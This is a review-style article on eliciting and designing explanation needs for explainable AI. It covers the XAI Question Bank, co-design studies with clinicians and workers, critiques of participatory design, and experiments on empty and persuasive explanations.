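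Records of past patients might have helped P1 more. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, a 2025 survey of clinicians, notes that using historical cases as evidence closely resembles how practitioners draw on their own experience. The mapping guide suggests showing similar cases, but P1 would also have needed to see each patient's treatment and its outcome.

The heading "risk factors to eliminate" could also mislead. The algorithm calculates how the *prediction* would change if the patient's record were different. The patient's real risk may not fall by the same amount when a doctor treats the factor, because the correlations a model learns from insurance claims may not be causal. Clinicians need medical evidence to judge the effect of a treatment, so the links in the revised design matter more than the percentages in the first one.

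### When no algorithm has the answer

The clinicians' questions about performance were harder to answer. The clinicians asked which patients the model might get wrong, such as those with certain conditions. The engineers thought they could describe the model's weaknesses in general terms, but doubted that these descriptions would apply widely or be useful. The team therefore showed how uncertain the model was about each prediction.

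This alerts a clinician to a doubtful prediction, but she still doesn't know whether the program does worse for patients with kidney disease. Its predictions could be wrong for all of them, even when it assigns those predictions high confidence. To find out, the team would have to test the program separately on those patients, which requires enough records but no explanation algorithm.

Opinions differ on how useful showing uncertainty is to users. The designers in the 2020 interviews repeatedly said that people could not act on confidence scores, but Liao and Varshney cite experiments in which showing uncertainty was better than explaining individual predictions at helping people decide when to rely on an AI system.

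If the guide has nothing suitable, Liao and colleagues suggest that engineers extract the information from the model's parameters or write a new technique. A team that starts early enough can also choose a simpler model that is easier to explain, even if it is less accurate. The hospital team could no longer do this because it had already settled on a neural network for its performance. Sometimes the answer comes from outside the model, as the vaccine information did.

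Some questions also fall outside the question bank. The researchers began a second trial with a crime-analysis product whose users set up their own models as well as reading predictions. These users asked what data a model required and how to configure it, so the team needed new categories of question.

The process also lets a team set priorities by voting instead of counting questions, with value to users on one axis and ease of delivery on the other. This is a sensible way to plan a release, but a question that no algorithm can answer will score badly for ease and may be forgotten. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, argue that a team should recognise a need whether or not anyone can satisfy it. A team could follow both pieces of advice by voting only on what to build first and keeping a list of the unanswered questions.

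### Beginners' questions and important questions

One clinician, P1, asked 12 of the 54 questions, while at least one other asked only three. Liao and colleagues noticed that participants' experience with AI affected the number and variety of questions they asked. If a team ranks categories by the number of questions, as the researchers did, someone like P1 can have four times as much influence as a beginner. It is safer to count the people who asked a question in each category, and the published figures for the hospital are counts of people.

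When users have few questions, the researchers suggest that designers use the bank as a checklist and ask users to mark what applies to them. They also suggest showing a scenario or a rough prototype if the product is unfamiliar, and breaking a complicated system into parts. Like the cards in Eiband's process, a checklist lets a nurse recognise a question she couldn't have put into words herself. But people may say yes to everything on it, as Deters and colleagues warned.

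Asking clinicians why they want to know something should make such easy agreement less of a problem. A team could make this follow-up stricter by asking what they would do with the answer. It could draw on *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, which used 14 interviews in education and medicine to link 12 categories of information to 60 actions. If nobody can name an action for an item on the hospital screen, the team has a reason to doubt that item before building it. This check might have caught the past emergency visit in the first design.

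The questions people ask most often are not always the ones they consider most important. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of household robots at work. The participants asked 1,893 questions and rated the importance of their own. Over a fifth of the questions were about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Only 6.1 per cent were about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, but participants rated these as the most important. "Why" questions were fairly common, at 9.8 per cent, but had the second-lowest average importance rating.

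Novices in the same study asked more about simple facts, while people with more experience of robots asked more about how the robot made decisions and handled difficulties. The number of questions in each category therefore depends partly on who takes part. The study used a video of a robot making salad, which is very different from a hospital, and the clinicians had good reasons for their "Why" questions. Still, the clinicians could have rated the importance of each question in a few minutes, which would have shown the team whether its four priorities were also the four that mattered most.

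### A list that began with algorithms

Liao, Gruen and Miller started with questions that algorithms could answer, so designers could act on most of them. This approach risked leaving out needs that XAI researchers had not worked on. The interviews partly corrected this, but the interviewees were designers. The researchers acknowledge that they asked no end users, that all the interviewees worked for one company, and that their list of questions is incomplete. They recommend extending it with questions from users of other kinds of system.

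Sipos and colleagues studied 12 art historians, who each used an AI image-search tool for their own research and thought aloud in sessions of about 25 minutes. The researchers did not prompt them to say what they needed explained. Three researchers then compared the recordings with the 49 questions in the question bank and added 11 more based on the needs they found.

A designer of explanation algorithms might not count several of these as explanation. The art historians wanted to know what a button did, which museum a picture came from, how many pictures from a museum the tool could find, and who had made the tool. They also wondered whether the tool was learning from what they did, and were confused about why it had chosen the pictures that appeared before they had searched for anything. Sipos and colleagues created a new category for questions about the user interface and added the rest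 to existing ones.

Sorting the questions was difficult even for people who knew the question bank well. The researchers often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and spent a lot of time telling such questions apart, so they wrote a definition for every question. A hospital team that gives clinicians the original wording as a checklist can expect similar trouble, particularly with terms like "instance" and "top rules".

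The hospital project does not show how much the question-driven process improves a product, because it had no comparison group. Nobody knows what the same team would have designed after ordinary interviews, and P4's objection to useless suggestions could well have come up in any conversation about the product. The team also included several XAI researchers, and a typical company would find the mapping step harder. The clinicians evaluated a later design, but Liao and colleagues could not publish the results because the company treated the last round of research and the final system as proprietary.

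They present the project as an illustration and the guide as a suggestion, which seems fair. They recommend training for teams without XAI specialists and provide a slideshow that explains the main techniques and links to tutorials. This would help a team carry out the process, but it is still unclear whether the process works better than one that needs fewer resources.

### Language models and the bank

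*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to answer questions from the question bank about another AI system. It turns the bank into 11 functions, one that retrieves a prediction and ten that explain it or describe the model and its data. When a user types a question in ordinary language, the language model chooses a function, runs it and puts the result into words. A doctor could therefore ask "And if she stopped smoking?" without knowing that this is a "What if" question. An existing explanation algorithm still does the calculation.

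The model chose the right function for 86 per cent of single questions and more than 90 per cent of those in long conversations. Over 90 per cent of its answers were faithful to the result the function returned. In a study with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns than with an older chat system that used the same explanations. The researchers did not test whether the explanations accurately described the underlying model.

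Such a system has the same limits as the original categories. None of the 11 functions retrieves what doctors did for similar patients, so P1 would still have no proper answer. The language model might choose the nearest function or reply from its general knowledge, and she might not notice the difference. Developers can add functions, but first they have to know that people will ask such questions. Wachowiak and colleagues similarly note that if a robot has not recorded what it did, a language model may invent an answer. Developers can therefore use a list of users' questions to decide what data to keep.

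Retrieval could help link risk factors to medical guidance, which the hospital team had to do by hand. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) combines a predictive model and explanation algorithms with a language model that searches a medical knowledge base before it writes. A system like this could find guidance for many more risk factors. However, fluent answers can still be unsafe. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications. A language-model assistant increased their engagement and their trust in the AI system. The paper argues that explanations should also help people reject wrong predictions.

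The mapping guide is much less useful for explaining a language model, because Liao and colleagues wrote it for models that learn from labelled examples to make predictions. An engineer can answer "How to be that" for a risk model by changing a patient's record and recalculating the score. A chatbot user will probably just ask the chatbot to explain itself, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can make the error harder to spot.

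People also ask language models for different things. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants could write a follow-up question after the model answered. They asked for sources 17.5 per cent of the time and asked how the model had arrived at its answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. The question bank's original question about sources concerns training data, which doesn't help someone check a single claim. The art historians' question about which museum a picture came from is closer to what that person needs. The programmers who discussed code generators also needed new categories of question, such as how to phrase a request.

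Privacy is another need that the nine categories barely touch. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups thought transparency should above all ensure accuracy and privacy. Only 28 per cent of the end users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of the builders. Participants rated 13 transparency features, including privacy policies and source citations, drawn mostly from earlier research. The ratings show which of those features people feel are missing, but users would have to raise any need that is not on the list themselves.

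## Workers and clinicians who help design explanations

In the hospital project, clinicians asked questions and the project team designed explanations to answer them. Other researchers have held co-design sessions where users make or change the proposed explanations themselves.

In *The AI-DEC*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024) made a deck of AI Explanation Design Cards for this purpose. Its four dimensions come from a theory of how manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers communicate. The researchers filled them with techniques from earlier work on XAI and design.

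| Dimension | What the user chooses | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The information in the explanation | System metrics, endorsement by peers or experts, counterfactual, causation, breakdown into subgoals, comparison, examples |
| Modality | The form it takes | Metaphor, badges, list, summary, everyday language, icons and pictures, diagrams and graphs |
| Frequency | When it appears | Once at a chosen moment, gradually, on demand |
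| Direction | Who can respond | One-way, two-way between user and system, multi-way among several users |

Each dimension also has a "Design your own!" card for anything the researchers left out.

The 16 participants had all used a decision-support system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in what the study calls management, which ranged from a recruiting director to crew members at a multinational chain where a program assigns their shifts.

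Each worker met one researcher in person for about an hour and received 50 dollars. The worker read the XAI Question Bank and picked the five categories that mattered most in dealing with the system. For each category, they built an explanation from as many cards as they liked, described it, and said how it would fit into their working day. The session ended with questions about the deck.

What people designed depended a good deal on how much the system left them to decide. Doctors, whose systems only gave advice, mostly wanted explanations that would help them do their work better. People whose schedules were set by a program wanted to regain some influence over them. Finance workers wanted both, as their system approved or rejected loans but left them to deal with the customer.

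### Two bankers with the same question

Two of the finance workers are useful to compare because both used a system that decides loan applications and both picked the category "How to be that". Here, the category means asking how a rejected customer could get the loan.

| | Loan officer, 35 | Banker, 21, new to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Causation, counterfactual | Counterfactuals that colleagues had used in similar cases, a breakdown of the steps, examples of senior colleagues' decisions |
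| Modality | List | Everyday language |
| Frequency | On demand | On demand |
| Direction | Two-way | Multi-way |

The loan officer, who advises borrowers, wanted to change an input and immediately see whether the system would allow a larger loan. The new banker was afraid of getting things wrong but found it "often uncomfortable to ask my manager every time". She wanted the explanation to show how more experienced people had handled similar cases, so she could check herself as she learned.

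A team that had only collected questions from the loan officer and the banker would have put them in the same category, and might well have given both people the same counterfactual. That would have suited the loan officer, but the banker also needed a record of what her colleagues had done, which no explanation algorithm can extract from the lending model. However, her design would show junior staff their seniors' mistakes along with their good decisions, and a bad habit at one branch could start to look like a rule.

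A single worker could also want different explanations for different people. One radiologist built two explanations for the same output. Experts would get a ranked list of other possibilities on request, as a second opinion. Trainees would get causes, examples and diagrams after every output, and could ask further questions.

Thirteen of the 16 participants said the deck helped them turn vague preferences into practical designs. An emergency doctor thought the four dimensions had made her consider details she would have missed if simply asked what she preferred. This praise may be slightly inflated, because participants gave it face to face to one of the deck's creators. Lee and colleagues also did not compare the cards with an ordinary interview.

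The criticism is probably more informative. Four participants thought the deck would be hard to use for an unfamiliar system, because people would not know what the system could do. They suggested first giving people a short summary of its abilities and limits. The difficulty matters because a team would ideally specify needs before anyone has used the product.

### Six paediatricians and a girl called Miriam

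Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, worked with fewer people but took the designs further, to finished drawings of screens. They designed explanations for a program that suggests diagnoses in child health. They call their method DoReMi, after its three phases: domain analysis, requirements elicitation and multi-modal interaction design.

For the domain analysis, the researchers read the literature on medical decisions and listed 20 pieces of information that might belong in an explanation of a diagnosis. The list included the evidence for and against the diagnosis, how common the condition is, and what a typical case looks like.

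Six Dutch paediatricians, with almost 19 years' experience on average, took part in the second phase. As a group they knew a little about AI and nothing about decision-support systems. They read the file of Miriam, a fictional seven-year-old who was restless and never finished her work. The file contained notes from a conversation with Miriam and her mother, and three questionnaires that her mother and her teacher had filled in. All six thought she probably had ADHD.

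The paediatricians then rated the importance of each piece of information from 1 to 5. They did this first for explanations they might give themselves, to a colleague or to Miriam's mother. Next they imagined a system that agreed with them about ADHD, and one that found nothing abnormal. In both of these cases, all the clinicians gave a 4 or 5 to the same seven items:

- the patient information the system had used
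- the evidence for its diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well it had done on similar cases

All the participants wanted the system to show contrary evidence, though not all of them thought it important to mention such evidence when they explained a diagnosis to somebody else. In the discussion afterwards, they said they valued being able to weigh the evidence for several diagnoses. They also expected to need less explanation as they got used to the system, but thought they would still want to know how certain it was and to see the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

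The clinicians' ratings showed which explanations mattered most, but not which ones they could have done without. Every one of the 20 items got a 5 from at least one clinician, and 80 per cent of the median ratings were above the middle of the scale. Deters and colleagues had warned that lists of explanations encourage high ratings like these. Because the ratings ruled nothing out, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues designed something for all 20 items. Picking five categories, as the workers did before using the cards, at least forces people to leave some out.

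### A pattern for evidence on both sides

The third phase produced 12 design patterns. A design pattern, an idea that goes back to the architect Christopher Alexander, is a reusable solution to a problem that keeps coming up. Here each pattern has a problem in the form "the user needs to know X" and an example screen, plus a rationale if the design involved a choice that was not obvious. This is the pattern for supporting and contradicting information:

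| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | The user needs to know which information supports the classification and which contradicts it. |
| Solution | Two bars at the top show the total support and the total contradiction. Below them, each feature has its own bar. All the bars run in the same direction, and colour distinguishes support from contradiction. |
| Rationale | With the totals at the top, the user can easily see the difference between them. Some earlier charts run the two types of bar in opposite directions, which makes their lengths harder to compare. |

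For a child like Miriam, an explanation might list high scores for attention problems as evidence for ADHD and a low score for hyperactivity as evidence against it. A designer working on loans or fraud could use the same layout with different features.

One of the researchers drew the first version of every pattern, and his co-authors, AI experts and interaction designers helped refine it. The paediatricians saw the results only in the evaluation, when the same six reread Miriam's case, looked at 12 screens in a booklet, and rated six statements about each screen.

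The clinicians generally found the screens understandable, giving each a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. But one clinician did not understand the screen for trying out different patient data. Another did not understand the table of the system's correct and incorrect diagnoses in similar cases, which the group rated the best screen for judging accuracy. A chart comparing the patient with similar cases was the only screen that every clinician gave a 4 for improving their decisions. The plain description of the condition did worst, with a median of 2 for helping them judge when to trust the system. None of the clinicians asked for more information.

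The clinicians were giving opinions about drawings, and none of them made a diagnosis with the system. In the experiment with the weather and sleep apps, how well people felt they understood was a poor indicator of how well they did. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues accept that only a working prototype can show the effects on understanding and trust, and were building one. They also report that each clinician's importance ratings were fairly consistent between the two studies, differing by 0.85 points on average. But most ratings were near the top of a five-point scale, so a difference of that size shows less agreement than it seems to.

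### Who decides the what and the how

Both studies separate what to explain from how to explain it, but they divide the two differently and assign the decisions to different people.

| Decision | AI-DEC | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| Which needs to put on the list | Liao and colleagues, in the Question Bank | The researchers, from the literature |
| Which needs matter most | The worker picks five categories | Clinicians rate them, and the researchers keep them all |
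| What information meets a need | The worker | The researchers, since the list already names the information |
| What form it takes | The worker, in general terms such as "list" | The researchers and design experts, in detail |
| When it appears and who can respond | The worker | The researchers and design experts |

Lee and colleagues treat the choice of question as the "what" and everything on the cards as the "how". Under Liao and colleagues' division, though, the content cards belong with the "what", because a counterfactual and an accuracy figure contain different information. In effect, the workers matched questions to explanations. In the hospital project, designers and engineers did this matching, while the paediatricians judged the information as a list and later judged the screens.

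*Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which twelve members of the public in the United States, Britain and Japan discussed whether four invented loan decisions were fair. Two of the applicants had very similar details, but the bank had accepted one and rejected the other. Participants said what else they would want to know to judge the decisions, and the researchers turned their answers into clickable screens. Three weeks later, the participants tried the screens and suggested changes. The researchers then tested an improved version online with 388 people, because the design might suit only the few people who had shaped it. The AI-DEC and DoReMi studies did not include this kind of check.

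Once people handle concrete designs, it becomes harder to separate what to explain from how to explain it. In the DoReMi pattern for certainty, for example, the researchers first defined certainty as the probability that the diagnosis was correct, but found that this could confuse people. A reader might take 50 per cent for a random guess, or assume that any lower figure meant another diagnosis was more likely. With four possible diagnoses, though, one at 40 per cent can be well ahead of the rest. To fix this presentation problem, the researchers switched to a measure based on correlation, expressed in five levels of ordinary language, but this also changed what the clinician was told.

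The loan officer's design has a similar complication. Its two-way interaction affects the content of the explanation as well as its presentation, because the system can show him what a change would do only if he can enter that change.

Some needs may not appear until people see a working system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes 18 months at a Norwegian hospital, where a team had a model that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model and showed them mock-ups, but learned very little. So the developers showed the clinicians the prediction without an explanation and waited for questions.

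When the model's prediction for the first baby matched the clinicians' assessment, nobody asked anything. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second baby, but the model predicted a 1 per cent risk, and one of them asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. Later, the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of film until they all saw the same thing. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could rewatch the peaks.

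The eighth baby provided the real test. The model estimated a 76 per cent risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment of the baby's movements. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to keep a closer watch on the child. (The hospital allowed the team to show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.)

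The clinicians needed the information in the graph, which a list of times would have given them equally well. But they could not express this need until they saw a real prediction that differed from their own judgment. Obaidi and colleagues had found interviews more efficient than focus groups or surveys for eliciting such needs, though *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* points out that they had not tested observation. The Norwegian evidence is also thin, since it comes from only three clinicians and nine babies. The graph could also mislead a clinician who sees a clenched fist at a peak, because they may assume that the fist caused the peak, which the graph does not show.

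A team that has to decide what to explain and how to present it at the same time can still separate the two questions by imagining the same information in another format. If the user could still do the task, they needed the information, not the particular format. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers clinical decision support, recommends starting with rough prototypes and treating prototyping and evaluation as a single cycle, with measurable criteria set in advance. This cycle should also allow changes to the content, unlike the loop in Eiband's process.

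### Consultation without power

Other researchers object that participants in such projects get to decide very little. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which talk of participation hides an unequal or exploitative relationship. They argue that much so-called participation is short-term consultation, in which experts choose whom to ask and when, and may not take the answers into account. They think just participation would need a long partnership that benefits both sides, and that this is difficult in a company and perhaps impossible for some products.

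Part of their argument is that a company wants to sell its product in many places without paying for a new consultation in each, so it sells a product designed around the first group's needs to people it never consulted. Design patterns are open to this objection because they are meant to be reused. A designer who finds the pattern for contradicting evidence in a library may never learn that it was developed with six paediatricians and a scenario about one fictional girl. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues did plan to test the patterns with patients and in adult diabetes care.

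In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much participants could decide in practice. They analysed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them.

| What happened in the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface, such as the explanations | 80 |
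| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its inputs or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how the researchers chose the papers, since a project that gave up on AI is unlikely to appear in a collection of AI projects. The first row is more awkward for anyone who co-designs explanations, because the interface is the only part that every project let participants influence. This is perhaps because an organisation can change the interface without changing the system's decisions.

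One interviewee defended a two-hour session with users as "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that such a session can be worse than nothing if it takes people's time for somebody else's purposes or gives an organisation an excuse not to offer them anything more.

A better defence is that needs specification is meant to gather information, and a radiologist can correctly tell a designer what trainees need explained whether or not the radiologist has any power over the product. The usual alternative is also worse. Nguyen and Zhu (2022), in *Towards Better User Requirements*, found that much XAI research involved people only at the end, to evaluate a system that researchers had designed by intuition. A good explanation can also give people some power, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing how the system reached it. Delgado and colleagues themselves want teams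 to explain AI systems to participants so that participants can take part in decisions about those systems.

This defence works fairly well for the paediatricians. They remain free to ignore the system, so an explanation that helps them judge its advice gives them much of what they need. Still, the researchers only consulted them. The paediatricians rated a list and drawings that other people had made, for a small payment the first time and a box of chocolates the second. Miriam's mother is in a weaker position, because clinicians rated what a parent ought to hear and the researchers did not ask any parents. Delgado and colleagues call people who answer for others in this way stand-ins, and doubt that one group can speak reliably for another.

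Helping to design explanations works less well for people whose shifts a program assigns. They had a larger part in the design than the paediatricians, but nobody had promised to build what they designed. Four of the five management workers designed explanations meant to help staff accept the system. Workers' lack of power can make the findings wrong as well as the process unfair. Someone who gets a bad shift may want to swap it, but if every design card is part of an explanation, that person will design an explanation, and the researcher will record a need for information when the person needed a say in the schedule.

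Some participants wanted to go beyond this limit. One crew member's design had the scheduling program report what it had done and where it was stuck, so that a person could step in. Five participants across the three fields wanted to use the cards with engineers while a system was still in development. They said they were often excluded from that stage.

Recent co-design studies have also left the larger decisions out of their sessions. For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), clinicians helped design a "cockpit" for checking the work of g-AMIE, an AI system that talks to patients about their symptoms. Researchers wanted to know what information clinicians need when they take over a patient or check a diagnosis, so they spent half of each session asking how the clinician used charts and data to make decisions, and the other half on a design activity.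 But they introduced the exercise by telling participants that the AI agent would propose the diagnosis and treatment plan and then come to them for final approval. Clinicians could shape how the checking worked, but the division of labour was already set for the exercise.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) drew on fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany, who had different qualifications and language backgrounds, and interviews with six AI experts. The researchers turned the results into requirements and design principles for explanations. They found that staffing and shift constraints affected what nurses needed from an explanation, but did not make these constraints a separate part of explanation design. That is a sensible limit for explanation design, but a shorter explanation helps a nurse on an understaffed ward much less than another colleague would.

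A team can guard against the distortion with little effort. Before showing participants any cards or screens, it can ask them what they would change about the system if they could change anything. It should record the requests that no explanation could satisfy and pass them to whoever can act on them. It should also tell participants at the start which decisions are still open, so they can judge whether the session is worth an hour of their time.

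## Studies that question whether users want or benefit from explanations

People who can ask for any change to an AI product often ask for something other than an explanation. Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) found this in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, a study of complaints about Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. They started with 45,448 reviews from Google's app store, then surveyed 286 people about the problems reported in those reviews.

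The researchers used reviews because people can write them without technical vocabulary. In Eiband's earlier interviews in Germany and India, many people lacked words such as "algorithm" and "personalisation". One reviewer wrote that they had asked Google Assistant to remind them in ten minutes to take a pizza out of the oven, and that the pizza burnt.

### Asking about problems first

In the first phase, the researchers identified problems in the reviews, which dated from April to August 2018. They kept the 9,960 reviews that had three stars or fewer and contained negative wording. A topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they tend to share, sorted these into 104 topics. Two researchers separately read the ten most typical reviews for each topic and named the underlying problem. After setting aside bugs and ordinary usability complaints, they had 30 problems related to the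 apps' automated decisions, such as Netflix recommendations that didn't match a viewer's taste.

In the second phase, the researchers turned each problem into a scenario of up to three sentences and surveyed other people about the scenarios. In one, Tom and Paula choose the most scenic route for an outing, and Google Maps switches to the shortest one while they are on the road. Each participant read ten scenarios and said how often something similar had happened to them. If it had, they described how they had coped and how the app could have supported them. They could suggest an explanation, a new setting or anything else.

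Users mostly wanted control. In 43 answers about how Facebook selects posts, they asked for more ways to control the news feed, and in 18 they asked for explanations. In 36 answers, people said they had already tried to change the feed directly, for instance by unfriending people, while in three they said they had searched for an explanation. Some Google Maps users wanted the app to ask permission before it changed their route.

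When people did want more information, they mainly wanted to know about the suggestion itself, not how the app had produced it. For problems with choosing something on Netflix, the most common request was for more detail about the films and shows (50 mentions). Netflix displayed a personal matching score, but one reviewer complained that every film was a 98 per cent match, and only one survey participant said she had followed the score.

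A plot summary describes a film, not an AI system, so wanting one isn't an explanation need. A team that began by asking "What would you like explained?" might have worked on the matching score and never heard about the summaries. It is safer to ask what went wrong, what the person did about it and what would have helped. The team can then separate needs for information about the system from needs for a new setting or a repair. Some of the Google Maps answers belong in the first group, because people wanted early warning of route changes and to know when the app's estimate of their position was uncertain.

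Defenders of explanation can reply that app reviews leave out people who don't realise that an algorithm is involved. Eiband and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62.5 per cent of participants did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their Facebook feed, and assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them. These people badly need an explanation but would be unlikely to ask for one in an app review.

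The method also makes requests for fixes more likely, because the researchers kept only negative reviews and then asked how the app could help with the problems in them. The survey participants had an average age of 24.5, and only 11 per cent used Google Assistant every week. Control and explanation also overlap, because a setting gives people little control unless they know what it does. Eiband and colleagues suggest combining the two by letting people change a setting and see how the results change.

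### Explanations with no information in them

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked to go first at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if given a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93 per cent if given an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

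In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations would also work for an app. Thirty people with a background in IT, in three groups of ten, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. They were told that she wanted to lose a few kilograms and did not like salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

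One group saw no explanations. Another read empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group learned that the app used the details to calculate how many calories and nutrients the mother needed. Afterwards, everyone rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
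|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I feel I have understood how the app processed the data (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The researchers asked eight questions about trust and understanding. Empty and real explanations had the same median score on six of them. On the other two, including the most direct question about trust, the median was one point higher for real explanations.

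Each group had ten people, so these results show only that the effect is worth testing on more people. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen the salad whatever they read, random assignment would still put all four in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The tie between empty and real explanations is just as uncertain, because four out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Eiband and colleagues therefore reported medians without significance tests and called for larger studies.

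The wording may also have mattered. One empty explanation said that people would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives no real reason, but it is a promise. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test with three groups of 63 people. Participants had to choose the age at which invented people should start claiming their US Social Security pension to receive the most money in total. After each of ten practice decisions, one group read an informative message about the best choice, another read an uninformative one, and the third read nothing. All three groups then decided ten new cases without help.

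People found the empty and informative messages equally satisfying, but readers of the informative ones made smaller errors in the new cases and earned higher accuracy-based bonuses than readers of the empty ones. The informative group's advantage over people who had read nothing was statistically significant for the bonuses but not for the errors.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers found a similar pattern with chess puzzles. An empty message might say that a move was the most advantageous, and an informative one that it attacked the king and rook at once. Players were about equally satisfied with both, but did better in later puzzles after the informative ones. The empty messages were not significantly more satisfying than no message, which the researchers had not expected.

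Other studies also disagree about whether people respond better to an empty explanation than to none. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had.

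Studies more consistently find that people's satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether an explanation informed them. A design team should therefore measure understanding as well as trust or satisfaction, for example with a task like the one in the pension study. Comparing users' beliefs with a target mental model, as Eiband's five-stage process requires, would also reveal an empty explanation. Eiband and colleagues recommend including a group that reads empty explanations, because otherwise researchers may attribute an effect to an explanation's content when any text would have produced it.

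These results are more damaging to the questionnaires than to explanations. The informative messages about pensions did teach people something they could use.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

In the pension study, people learned a rule and then worked alone. More often, a user sees an AI system's answer and must decide whether to accept it. An explanation helps if it leads users to accept more right answers, reject more wrong ones, or both.

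Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The second column of figures below is derived from their reported results.

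| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The first conclusion looks too strong for these figures. The full reasoning text made people accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53 and 58 per cent comes from about five judgements. The advantage of showing both sides is almost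 as small, though in the expected direction. The six paediatricians who helped develop design patterns also wanted to see the evidence against a diagnosis.

Other studies also found that explanations can mislead. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on an AI system's predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and decisions were about as accurate overall as without explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues with a similar result for general-knowledge questions. In that study, people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies or saw sources, which let readers check an answer in a way that a fluent argument may not.

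Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of electricity forecasts on five tasks and found no improvement in accuracy on any of them. However, they used language models in place of human readers, so the result is weak evidence about people.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several earlier experiments in which explanations made people more accurate, along with others that contradict them. In one experiment on predicting incomes, showing people similar cases helped them when the AI was right, while explanations based on influential inputs tended to make them rely too much on the AI when it was wrong.

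Whether an explanation helps evidently depends on its form and the task, so a team can't assume that its own will help. In most of these experiments, researchers chose the explanation that participants received, which arguably doesn't test explanations based on users' needs. Xuan and colleagues' chat system, which fitted the explanation to the question, did help people.

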